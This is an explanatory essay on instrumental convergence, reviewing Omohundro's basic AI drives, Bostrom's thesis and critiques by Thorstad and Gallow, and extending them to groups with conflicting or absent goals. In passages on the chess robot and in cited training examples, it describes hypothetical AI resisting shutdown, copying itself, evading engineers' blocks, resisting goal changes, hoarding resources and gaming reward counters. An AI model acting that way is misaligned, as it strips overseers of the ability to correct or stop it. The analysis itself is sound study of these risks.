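# Instrumental convergence in populations of agents with inconsistent or absent final goals

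## What instrumental convergence is, and what it means for goals to be inconsistent or absent

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims will tend to seek the same means, such as money, information or their own survival. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both were writing about artificial intelligence and wanted to predict something about a machine without knowing its goals, though Bostrom also applies the idea to humans.

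The claim is usually stated for a single agent with a settled aim. But in many populations, the members want incompatible things, change their minds, or (like bacteria) want nothing at all. Whether such a population can still end up gathering resources, persisting or expanding, whatever its members want, is a separate question. We call that outcome population-level convergence.

### Ends and means

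An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else. If a woman buys a plane ticket to visit her sister, we can treat the visit as her final goal here. The ticket is instrumental, because she would stop buying tickets if her sister moved in next door.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI, also uses plane tickets to warn against inferring a drive from a common behaviour. Almost everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but they got it to travel somewhere, not because they have a special urge to buy tickets. Bostrom makes the same point with tax returns. Filing one serves nearly everybody's goals because it averts trouble, but nobody would call it a drive.

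The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people seem to value their own survival for its own sake, but Bostrom argues that an agent that did not would still, in a fairly wide range of conditions, have reason to stay in existence, because it could then keep working towards whatever it does value. Something useful as a means can also become an end in itself. Arbital gives the example of human curiosity. Natural selection favoured creatures that learned useful facts, and humans came to enjoy finding things out whether or not the facts are useful.

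Theorists usually describe an agent's final goals with a utility function, u, which assigns a number to each outcome. If the agent prefers outcome x to outcome y, then u(x) is greater than u(y). A consistent agent acts as if it were maximising u. When outcomes are uncertain, this means choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) describes this as a substantive assumption about how an agent chooses, not about what it wants. A utility function can rank paperclips, human happiness or a quiet life above everything else.

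Convergence then becomes a claim about many utility functions at once. Arbital compares an agent that wants to make diamonds with one that wants to make paperclips. Both need energy, and the best way of moving energy around probably does not depend much on which product it is for. Tarsney informally defines a convergent instrumental goal as a means that a rational agent would be more likely than not to pursue if its utility function were drawn at random, with no bias towards any outcome. Arbital sets a stricter threshold, an admittedly arbitrary 90 per cent of utility functions. Both definitions allow exceptions, which are easy to invent; for example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips without superconductors will not build superconductors.

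### Useful, pursued, accumulated

"Instrumental convergence" can refer to at least three different claims, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them:

- Usefulness: some means would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
- Pursuit: a wide range of agents will in fact try to get that means.
- Accumulation: a population ends up with more of it.

Bostrom's formulation joins the usefulness claim to the pursuit claim with the word "implying". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) separates the two, calling them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and denies that the second automatically follows from the first. An agent with several goals may turn down a means that would serve most of them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares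 about other people, fairness and the law.

A means can help an agent reach its goal and still be worse than an alternative. Arbital gives the example of someone being offered a ticket to San Francisco for $20,000. The ticket would get the traveller there, but so would a $400 ticket from another seller. To show that agents will pursue a means, one therefore has to show that they would judge it better than their other available options, not just that it helps.

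Accumulation means that a population's total resources grow, which can fail to happen even when every agent is trying to acquire more. If ten families bid for five houses, all ten pursue housing, but there are still five houses at the end. Bostrom makes a related concession that a latecomer may have no opportunity to expand where competitors have already secured the accessible resources. He also acknowledges that rivals complicate the case for convergence in ways he does not claim to understand fully.

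Accumulation can also happen without anyone trying, through selection, which is change in a population because some kinds of member survive, grow or leave copies more than others. Suppose a dish holds 50 bacteria of a strain that stores sugar and 50 of a strain that stores none, and the stored sugar lets the first strain double every hour while the second stays at 50. After five hours there are 1,600 sugar-storers, and their share of the population has risen from half to about 97 per cent. The average bacterium now holds nearly twice as much sugar as at the start, though no bacterium has changed its behaviour or valued anything. The accumulation claim is therefore true of the dish even though the pursuit claim, at least in any sense that involves goals, is false of every bacterium in it.

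The claim about accumulation matters most for a population with inconsistent or absent goals, but the standard definition leaves it out.

### Three ways for goals to be inconsistent

Goals are inconsistent when no single ranking of outcomes fits them. Even a single agent can have inconsistent goals. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(juice) > u(tea), which would make the utility of tea greater than itself. Making the preferences stronger or weaker would not help, because they would still form a cycle.

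We cannot simply assume that inconsistent agents like this are rare, even though they are easy to exploit. The man will trade his juice and a penny for coffee, then the coffee and a penny for tea, then the tea and a penny for juice, and end up with his juice again but three pence poorer. Some writers infer that any process which optimises agents hard enough will weed out those that do not maximise expected utility. Tarsney is sceptical of that inference, though he assumes expected utility maximisation for his own purposes. Bostrom gives a reason for doubt in the similar case of incoherent beliefs, which expose their holder to bets that are certain to lose money. An agent who never meets a clever bookmaker, or who refuses to bet, loses very little and saves the effort of making its beliefs coherent. The same seems likely to hold for circular preferences.

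Goals can also be inconsistent between agents, even when each agent is coherent. Suppose two brothers inherit a house, and one wants to live in it while the other wants to sell it. Each brother has a utility function, but no single ranking can represent them both. If they had also inherited a car, and one wanted the house and the other the car, their goals would differ without conflicting, and one plan could satisfy both. A short forum essay, *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, argues that large and varied groups should cooperate on very general means, but it assumes that their goals differ without conflicting. It suggests that something similar would happen where goals do conflict, but says that things then get a lot more complicated.

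Goals can also be inconsistent over time. Bostrom cites Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who is indifferent to any suffering that will fall on a future Tuesday. On Monday he prefers agony the next day to the mildest pain on Wednesday, but when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as anyone would. He has a definite preference on each day, and the two preferences contradict each other. Bostrom also gives the more ordinary example of a person who decides to have a child without particularly liking children, expecting to love this one once it arrives. This person accepts a change in their goals, which fits poorly with the claim that protecting one's present goals from change is a convergent means. Bostrom acknowledges that people often seem happy to let their values drift.

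### Having no goals

A system with absent goals follows rules, copies itself or acts at random without valuing any outcome. Bostrom warns against the habit of speech that hides this, as when people say that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate, or that the car didn't want to start.

The boundary between having a goal and following a rule is less sharp than the examples suggest. Because a utility function only describes how an agent acts, one can always write down a function that a vending machine "maximises", with high utility for dropping a can when a coin goes in and low utility for anything else. A better test for a goal is whether the behaviour changes when the usual means of reaching it stops working. The traveller buys a plane ticket because she expects it to get her to her sister, and when it would not, she does something else. The vending machine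 turns its coil even when there is no can on it, which is evidence that it is following a rule.

Some systems fall in between. Arbital describes a program that doesn't understand that computing power is useful to it. When its programmers add computing power, the program does better, and training reinforces whatever behaviour accompanied the change. Repeated reward may lead the program to act much as if it sought computing power, though it never planned to get any. A more sophisticated agent would arrive at similar behaviour by reasoning.

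An indifferent agent ranks all outcomes as equally good, so its utility function is consistent but flat. It would have no reason to acquire anything and no inconsistency to resolve.

### A committee that cannot rank its projects

A small committee brings several of these distinctions together. Ana, Ben and Chloe must choose between projects x, y and z. Each of them has a clear order of preference:

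| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | x | y | z |
| Ben | y | z | x |
| Chloe | z | x | y |

They vote on the projects two at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer x to y, so x wins by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer y to z, so y wins that contest. But Ben and Chloe prefer z to x. The majority prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, the same circle as with tea, coffee and juice, although no individual on the committee has circular preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses the same pattern of rankings to explain it. The encyclopedia's companion entry, *Arrow's Theorem*, describes a similar case as having no social ordering of the alternatives, only a cycle.

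The committee's decision will depend on the order in which it compares the projects, so whoever writes the agenda can pick the winner. If the committee compares x with y first and then compares the winner with z, it chooses z. If it starts with y and z, it chooses x, and if it starts with z and x, it chooses y.

Suppose the present budget covers none of the three projects, and a fourth motion proposes a larger budget. Ana votes for it because x needs money, Ben because y does, and Chloe because z does. The motion passes unanimously, and would pass at any point on the agenda. The group agrees on a means even though it has no consistent ranking of its ends.

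The unanimity depends on how much the members dislike losing. Suppose Ana values x at 10, y at 6 and z at 2, where doing nothing is worth 0. More money is then good for her whichever project wins. If she instead thinks z is harmful and values it at −20, and regards each project as equally likely to win, the expected value of a funded project is (10 + 6 − 20) / 3, or about −1.3, so she should vote against the budget. A severe enough conflict over what the money will buy can therefore stop the members from agreeing to seek more of it, even though cyclical preferences alone do not.

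The inconsistency comes from the members' rankings together with the voting rule. Suppose the committee instead gave two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third, a method that goes back to Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. Every project would score three points, and this three-way tie would be a consistent ranking, though it wouldn't help the committee choose. Borda's method has its own defect, because the group's ranking of two options can depend on how people rank a third. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some such defect is unavoidable. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets all five of his conditions, each of which looks reasonable.

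### Is the committee an agent, and does anyone have to want the money?

If the committee is an agent, then an agent with inconsistent goals has pursued a convergent means, and the usual thesis needs to be extended to cover it. If the committee is not an agent, the example contains three ordinary agents with consistent goals, each doing what Bostrom would predict, and only the way their votes are combined is new.

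The example does not settle which description is right. On one influential view, something is an agent if the best way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as having beliefs and desires. By that standard the committee is a mixed case, because an observer could predict with some confidence that it will ask for more money, but could not predict which project it will fund without seeing the agenda. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have used results about voting to argue that group agency does not reduce to the agency of a group's members. Flanagan (2017) rejects their argument and concludes that group agency, unlike individual agency, is not rational. If that is right, circular preferences don't prove that the committee isn't an agent. Others would not treat groups as agents at all, and would explain everything by what the members do, including how they vote tactically.

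The budget could also grow without anyone wanting it to. In the example, all three members want it to grow, though only as a means. But suppose they never vote on the budget, and the finance office sets each year's figure at whatever the committee spent the year before, plus any overrun. Ana, Ben and Chloe argue only about projects, the projects run over, and the budget rises. They might even prefer a smaller one. The accumulation claim would be just as true of this committee, but Bostrom's thesis would not explain the growth, because his explanation relies on agents' reasons for seeking a means, and nobody here sought a larger budget.

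## The original accounts: Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro and Bostrom both explain convergence in terms of individual agents, but they differ over agents with inconsistent goals. Omohundro argues that such an agent will tend to repair itself until a single utility function describes it. Bostrom takes the final goal as given and is less sure that agents face pressure to become coherent.

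### A robot that only wants to play chess

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) set out to show that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on the same paper, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. This definition does not depend on what the goal is, or on whether the system runs on neural networks or hand-written rules.

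Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", not an urge that the robot feels. Counteracting a drive is difficult. If engineers block the robot's access to its own code, Omohundro expects the robot to treat the block as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden calculations.

The drive to self-improvement arises because a better program helps the robot in every later game. Suppose the robot plays 100 games a day and can spend a week rewriting its code so that each game takes 10 per cent less time. It loses 700 games during the rewrite and then gains about 11 a day, so it makes up the loss after roughly nine weeks. A robot that will be scrapped in a month should not do the rewrite. A rewrite is also risky, because a mistake that changed the robot's goal would make every later game worse by the standard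 of its current goal. Omohundro therefore expects systems to study how they work and state their goals clearly before they change anything.

The robot has reason to protect its utility function from other people too. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects it to resist any attempt to make it value draughts as well as chess, because it would then play less chess. It also has to protect the way it measures success. If its goal is to maximise an internal counter of games won, it can add to the counter without ever playing. Omohundro thinks this danger disappears if the goal refers to actual games rather than to the counter.

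The goal of winning at chess also gives the robot a reason to protect itself, because it can't win games if it is unplugged. Omohundro expects it to try to stop anyone from unplugging it, and to copy itself to different places so that no single accident destroys every copy. Each copy will still usually try to survive, because it can be surer of its own commitment to chess than of the others'.

The chess robot will also seek money, computing power and raw materials, because having more of them helps achieve almost any goal. It has a reason to acquire them early, since it can then use them for longer and rivals cannot take them first. Its goal mentions only chess, so the goal gives it no reason to spare the current owners.

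Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, gives a more mathematical argument for efficiency, using two programs that share a fixed amount of memory, S. If the first program gets s units and takes time T₁(s), the second gets the rest and takes T₂(S − s). The total time is lowest where T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s), so that one more unit of memory would save the same time in either program. If an extra unit would save the first program five seconds and losing it would slow the second by only two, the system should move that unit to the first. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle and applies it to hearts and lungs, corporations, cities and ecosystems. For the heart and lungs, reproductive success can stand in for utility. It is less clear what could play that role in an ecosystem, where the success of one species often means the failure of another.

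### Bostrom's five values

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If so, we could not infer a machine's values from its intelligence, but we might still predict some of its actions, because most final goals would give it some of the same reasons to act.

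His instrumental convergence thesis is that several instrumental values would make an agent's goal more likely to be realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The second half of the quoted phrase matters for a population, because other agents are part of each agent's situation. Bostrom discusses five such values, and allows exceptions to all of them:

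| Instrumental value | Why it helps | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals) | An agent that keeps its goals will go on serving them | Changing them would win trust, or storing them costs too much |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Reliable advice is available, or thinking costs more than it gains |
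| Technological perfection | Better technology gets more value out of the same inputs | The technology is costly to adopt, or harms the agent's position |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal | The agent cannot use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

In the formal models that Bostrom cites, the value of information is the difference between what an agent can expect to achieve with it and without it. Suppose one of two boxes contains £10. An agent who has to guess can expect £5 and one who knows the right box gets £10, so the information is worth £5. Information that would not change any decision is worth nothing. Bostrom's example of an agent that stops needing to think is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

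The improvements Bostrom calls "technological perfection" do not benefit every agent. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers who foresaw that the looms would destroy the value of their skills had good reasons to oppose them. Bostrom concludes that one has to judge a technology's benefits and drawbacks against the final values of particular agents in a particular society. Two members of a population can therefore disagree about whether the same invention is an improvement.

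Bostrom's most far-reaching argument about resources is that even an agent with a modest goal may have reason to keep using them after it seems to have enough. His example is an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. If the chance of a mistake starts at one in a thousand and each check halves it, ten checks reduce it to about one in a million, and an eleventh would still help a little. The argument applies only if the agent doesn't have to give up something it values more to keep checking.

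### What the agent has to understand

Both accounts require an agent that can reason about the world outside its task. The chess robot has to infer that being unplugged would reduce the number of games it wins. An ordinary chess program cannot infer this, because it searches only board positions, and none of them contains a plug. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects on these grounds that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches.

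The objection holds for ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro limits his claim to sufficiently powerful systems that can model the future effects of their actions. Bostrom likewise thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, and he concentrates on machines far cleverer than any human. Neither argument applies to a system without goals, such as a bacterium.

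*AI prediction case study 5*, from a paper Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote, separates two versions of Omohundro's claim. The weaker version is that an AI of a generic design could develop these drives. On their analysis, this is almost certainly true, because each step makes the system better at achieving its original goal. The stronger version, that such an AI very likely would develop them, needs further assumptions. Humans are the obvious test case, and many of them neither maximise expected utility nor try to become more rational. Some have even distrusted learning, as the Puritan John Cotton did when he warned that learned and witty people were fitter to act for Satan.

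A reader's reply beneath the case study fairly objects to part of this evidence, pointing out that someone who gives up mental sharpness for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as the theory would predict. People who do not behave like maximisers of anything are harder to explain away, and Omohundro's argument depends on such people being unusual.

### When it pays to change one's goals

Omohundro regards the exceptions to goal preservation as rare and artificial, and some of them are. An agent whose utility depends on how long its own stored utility function reads zero should set that function to zero. An agent short of memory might delete part of its utility function it never expects to use.

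Omohundro credits one of the other, more ordinary cases to Carl Shulman, who noticed that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and then show them to an opponent. Revenge may waste resources and achieve nothing once the harm has happened, but an opponent who knows the agent wants it will be more reluctant to attack. Omohundro later added a poor system that accepts a marketer's money to promote his products, a defeated military system that accepts modified goals, and a criminal system that agrees to value obeying the law to stay out of prison. If the enemy would otherwise destroy the defeated system, accepting is rational by its original goals, because a modified utility function that keeps even a tenth of them serves them better than destruction would.

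Bostrom similarly argues that an agent might miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word, so it could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let its partners inspect the change. Other agents might also want it to have different goals and reward it for changing them.

All of these ordinary cases involve another agent, whether an opponent to deter, a buyer for the agent's loyalty or a partner to reassure. A solitary agent has none of these, so goal preservation looks like a safer prediction for it than for a member of a population, especially a population whose members can read and rewrite their own goals. These exceptions to goal preservation don't undermine the other convergent values, because in most of them the agent changes its goals to survive or gain resources.

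### How an inconsistent agent loses its money

Omohundro argues that agents with inconsistent goals waste resources. He imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive around in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving their situation. The argument is usually called the money pump, because a trader can profit from such preferences. Suppose the traveller holds a ticket to Chicago, and a trader offers to swap it for one to New York, then New York for Memphis, then Memphis for Chicago, charging $10 each time. A traveller who accepts all three offers ends up with the original ticket and $30 less, and the trader can then repeat the cycle.

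Omohundro sees several pressures against inconsistent preferences. In an economy, other agents have an incentive to look for a person's inconsistencies and take her money. In biology, competitors exploit irrational behaviour and natural selection tends to remove it. These pressures work only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, but a system that examines its own design can look for weaknesses that nobody has found. Omohundro says it will remove them if doing so does not take too many resources. The result would be an agent that maximises expected utility. He later compared such agents to an attractor towards which self-improving systems move as they gain resources.

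The theory behind this conclusion goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their approach derives an agent's utility function from its preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if they meet certain conditions. These include transitivity, which rules out circular preferences, and completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good.

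The theorem does not show that an agent who breaks its conditions will lose anything, although Omohundro states it as though it did. That claim needs separate arguments, such as the money pump. Even if the traveller's story succeeds completely, it rules out only circular preferences. Concluding that an agent must acquire a utility function would require further arguments for the other conditions.

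### Avoiding the loss without becoming consistent

The pump also depends on how we describe the traveller's options. *Consistencies as meta preferences* discusses a similar circle around San Francisco Bay, and points out that travelling it can be rational for someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose. This person prefers different places at different times and gets what they want by moving. But if we may always redescribe the options until the circle disappears, having a utility function means as little for a traveller as it did for the vending machine.

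An agent can also look ahead. Suppose the traveller knows that exactly these three offers are coming. If she accepts the Memphis ticket, she will then swap it for the Chicago ticket and end up where she began, $30 poorer. If she refuses it, she keeps the New York ticket, which she prefers to Chicago. So she pays $10 for the New York ticket and stops, even though her preferences are still circular. The trader would need a more elaborate scheme to exploit her.

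Even an agent that remains exploitable may lose very little. *AI prediction case study 5* observes that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but rarely hand over their money repeatedly in the same blatant way. Calculating the expected utility of every action is also impossible in practice, so a real agent can only get part of the benefit of full consistency. Becoming a maximiser might also be dangerous for an agent that does not fully understand itself. If it forgets to write something it cares about into its utility function, its future self will sacrifice that thing for the smallest gain elsewhere. A group of agents might agree to stay a little irrational for the sake of group cohesion.

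These replies suggest that how strong the pressure is depends on how often others actually exploit the agent, so it should be strong in a fiercely competitive market and weak where agents leave one another alone. Omohundro's condition that the repair must not use too many resources already allows for this.

A more basic reply is that exploitation is bad, but an agent can avoid it without having a utility function. Suppose a woman cannot decide whether to keep her family home or sell it for £300,000. If she were indifferent, one more pound would persuade her to sell, yet she is still undecided at £301,000. Her preferences are incomplete but not circular.

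The gap seems to leave her open to exploitation. Suppose she turns down £300,000, which is permissible since she does not prefer the money to the house. A year later she accepts an offer of £290,000, which also seems permissible. If the extra year made no difference to her otherwise, she now has £10,000 less than she could have had, and she certainly prefers £300,000 to £290,000.

She can avoid this by never choosing something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she has refused £300,000, she will also refuse £290,000. This requires her to remember her past choices, but not to decide what the house is worth.

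Once she has refused the higher offer, she acts as if the house were worth more than £290,000 to her, so a defender of Omohundro could answer that she now behaves as though she had made up her mind. But if her first offer had been £280,000 and she had refused it, the rule would have let her accept £290,000. Her choice depends on the order of the offers, so no fixed price for the house predicts it. The argument from exploitation therefore gives her a reason to be careful, but not to complete her preferences.

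The two brothers who inherited a house could use the same rule, counting one option as better than another only when they both prefer it. They disagree about whether to sell, so as a pair they have no preference between keeping the house and selling it for £300,000. But they both prefer selling for £300,000 to selling for £290,000, so if they have refused £300,000, they can agree to refuse £290,000 without either brother giving way about whether to sell.

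### More than one agent

Omohundro mostly describes other agents as competitors for resources or as those who punish inconsistency. A rational system that wants what others have will consider trade, but also theft and murder. But fighting over resources can easily leave everyone with less. In a summary on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), he describes each side in a conflict as making itself so complicated that its rivals must waste resources on understanding it. If two agents have 100 units of energy each, and each spends 30 on disguising itself and deciphering the other, their combined energy falls from 200 units to 140.

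The waste gives them an incentive to coexist peacefully. Omohundro adds that a weaker agent may survive alongside a stronger one, because posing a difficult problem is easier than solving it. Multiplying two large primes is quick, for example, but no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. His argument relies on the unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

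Bostrom's strongest conclusions are about a "singleton", an agent that has no significant rivals and can decide policy for the whole world. He argues that a very wide range of goals would lead such an agent to expand through space without limit. Even a singleton might hold back if it feared that it would not stay united. A world government, for example, might have reason not to develop a useful technology that would also help rebels. A population united under one authority therefore need not pursue every means that would serve its members.

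In some populations it may not be clear how many agents there are. Bostrom imagines software agents that copy themselves, swap memories and download one another's skills. He suggests that it may make more sense to count them by their final values than by their bodies, in which case an agent could survive the loss of any particular body as long as its goals persisted. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a more extreme example of shared goals overriding individual self-preservation. If two AIs have the same goals, the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the other can take control.

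The harder case for this inquiry is a group whose goals conflict. Omohundro remarks in his talk that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. The committee of Ana, Ben and Chloe is an example. If it has chosen project y and a contractor offers to switch it to x for £300, Ana and Chloe vote in favour. Ben and Chloe then vote to pay £300 to switch to z. Finally, Ana and Ben vote to pay £300 to return to y, so the committee has spent £900 and has the same project as before.

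A single agent in this position would bear the whole loss and could change its own preferences to prevent another. If the committee's members share the bill equally, each pays only £300, and any permanent choice leaves someone with their least favourite project. Whichever project is in place, two of the three would like to switch again. Members who looked ahead might still accept a ban on switching to save money. The ban would protect the committee from the contractor, but its majority preferences would still be circular.

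## The objection that a useful means need not be pursued

Omohundro and Bostrom both infer what an agent will do from what would help it. Several philosophers accept much of what they say about what would help an agent but object to the inference. These philosophers have a single agent in mind, and some of their objections are weaker against a claim about a population.

### How much power an agent would have to want

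Thorstad assesses the argument that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity in the process. Even if most agents did pursue power, disempowerment would not follow, because it also depends on how much power they pursue. Thorstad pursues money by hoping for a monthly salary, but far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks control over all of humanity. The argument therefore needs a further claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some means so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

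Thorstad's bank robbery example helps show what such agents would have to be like. Suppose a man values the haul at 50, the harm to staff and customers at −60, and the breach of the law at −20. The total is −30, so he doesn't rob the bank. An agent that cared only about money would count just the 50 and rob it. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs agents whose other goals are missing or too weak to restrain them. Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. An agent might care far too little about the harm, counting it as −5, for example. Or it might count the harm correctly but value money so highly that some haul within its reach outweighs everything else.

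Some defenders expect the training of AI systems to produce agents like these. They cite an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs.

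Thorstad replies that many of the real cases involve very simple systems, and that a superintelligent system need not understand its instructions so crudely. When he put Russell's case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, it refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can understand a moral objection without sharing it, and it gives up nothing by refusing in a hypothetical case. But Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so he does not need to show that future systems will behave well. He makes a similar case against the mathematical theorems that some researchers offer in support of that claim.

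The man stays at home because he has all three concerns and can weigh them against each other. In a population, these concerns may belong to different people. Someone who cares only about money then has nothing to weigh against the robbery, and someone whose sole concern is fairness can only try to stop it. A population is also more likely than a single person to include a rare exception. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to rob the bank, the chance that at least one is willing exceeds 99.99 per cent.

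A robbery transfers money without adding to it, though, so a few ruthless members need not make the population richer overall, but moderate members may. If a million households each save £100 a month for emergencies, their savings grow by £1.2 billion a year, although no household is pursuing a sum anywhere near that large. Thorstad's point about degree is therefore an objection to the claim that a single agent would seize enormous power, but not to the claim that a population would accumulate a great deal.

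### Choosing an agent's desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also distinguishes between finding something useful and pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him, but he values the time it would take more than the money. He adds that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without downsides, it is trivially useful, but so are birthday candles without downsides. If it means having more options, it may not always be useful, because more options take longer to consider and can make other people resentful.

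*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Buying a £1 lottery ticket makes someone more likely to become rich than burning the pound would, but perhaps not more likely than investing it would. Whether the ticket promotes her goal depends on what we compare it with.

Gallow tests the pursuit claim directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about, and represents them with a utility function. An outcome can include how Sia got there, so she may, for example, dislike interrupting her calculation of pi to gather resources. He then supposes that the utilities are random, in a sense that involves three conditions:

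- On average, we expect every outcome to satisfy her equally well.
- She is as likely to value an outcome at some amount above that average as at the same amount below it.
- Learning how much she values one outcome tells us nothing about how much she values another.

If Sia has only two options in a single decision, these conditions make her equally likely to prefer either. Any set of desires that makes her prefer A to B has a counterpart in which the value she gives each outcome is flipped around the average, so that 3 above becomes 3 below. The counterpart is just as likely, and it makes her prefer B to A. This holds even if A is "acquire resources" and B is "do nothing".

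When Sia has three or more options, she is more likely to choose some than others. Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, and an average of many random numbers tends to fall near the middle, so a gamble is less likely to be the best option or the worst. If the values of outcomes are normally distributed, the spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss and about 0.32 for ten equally likely outcomes. If Sia can choose one certain outcome or either of two gambles, each with ten different, equally likely outcomes, she will choose the certain outcome about 43 per cent of the time and each gamble about 28 per cent.

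This bias does not help Bostrom's argument much. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because Sia cannot foresee what she will choose afterwards.

### Would Sia keep her desires?

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, in line with Bostrom's thesis. In his example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or she can adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Because she may care about whether her desires change, three outcomes matter:

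| Outcome | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| Keep her desires and take a | 4 | 4 |
| Keep her desires and take b | 7 | 3 |
| Change her desires and take a | 5 | 5 |
| What Sia does | Keeps them and takes b | Changes them |

Sia changes her desires only if the third outcome has the highest number. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she will keep her desires two times in three. Keeping them is more likely because it gives her two chances to find something good instead of one, and the probability would grow with the number of prizes. With nine prizes to choose among, she would keep her desires nine times in ten.

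But suppose there are only two prizes and Sia can choose among three different sets of new desires, each leading to its own outcome. Five outcomes now matter, and she can reach two of them by keeping her desires. Keeping them is still her most likely single choice, at 40 per cent, but there is a 60 per cent chance that she will switch to one of the new sets. For Gallow, a "bias" towards an act means only that Sia is more likely to choose it than if all her options were equally likely. He compares this to people asked for a number between one and a billion, who are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but not at all likely to say either.

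The same reasoning produces a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. If Sia sees one of five prizes each day and can take it or wait, she will wait on the first day four times in five, because the first prize is her favourite only one time in five. Gallow shows that this bias is not a drive to survive. If Sia can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time she lives, for up to three rounds, she has four plans, three of which start with roulette. If each plan is equally likely, she will probably play roulette in the first round.

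Under Gallow's third condition, knowing that Sia loves a world with 100 paperclips gives us no information about whether she would like one with 101. Few real agents would have desires like this, which suggests that his conditions are too permissive. If we knew only that Sia wanted as much as possible of some unknown product, we could expect better tools to look useful to her whatever the product was. Gallow could fairly reply that this is an assumption about her desires, and that his conclusion is that convergence needs such assumptions, but this one is fairly mild.

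In a related objection, a reader argued online that most random utility functions would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow replied that he was unsure what Sia would do, because two biases compete in such a case. His results suggest that one bias favours acts that open up more choices, while the other often disfavours those acts because their consequences are hard to foresee.

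A bias too weak to help us predict what one agent will do can still help us predict what a population will do. Gallow's probabilities describe our ignorance about Sia, but we can also read them as the spread of desires among many agents with conflicting goals. If 1,000 agents with independent desires face the two-prize choice, about 667 will keep their desires, and the number will almost always be between 620 and 715. If all 1,000 are copies of one system, they will all do the same thing, so predicting the population is as hard as predicting a single agent.

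Resources can accumulate even if agents have no bias toward gathering them. Suppose half the agents prefer to gather ten units of energy a year and the others prefer to gather none. A randomly chosen agent is as likely to gather energy as not, but the average gain is five units a year. The total would stay level only if the others used up or destroyed energy as fast as the gatherers collected it.

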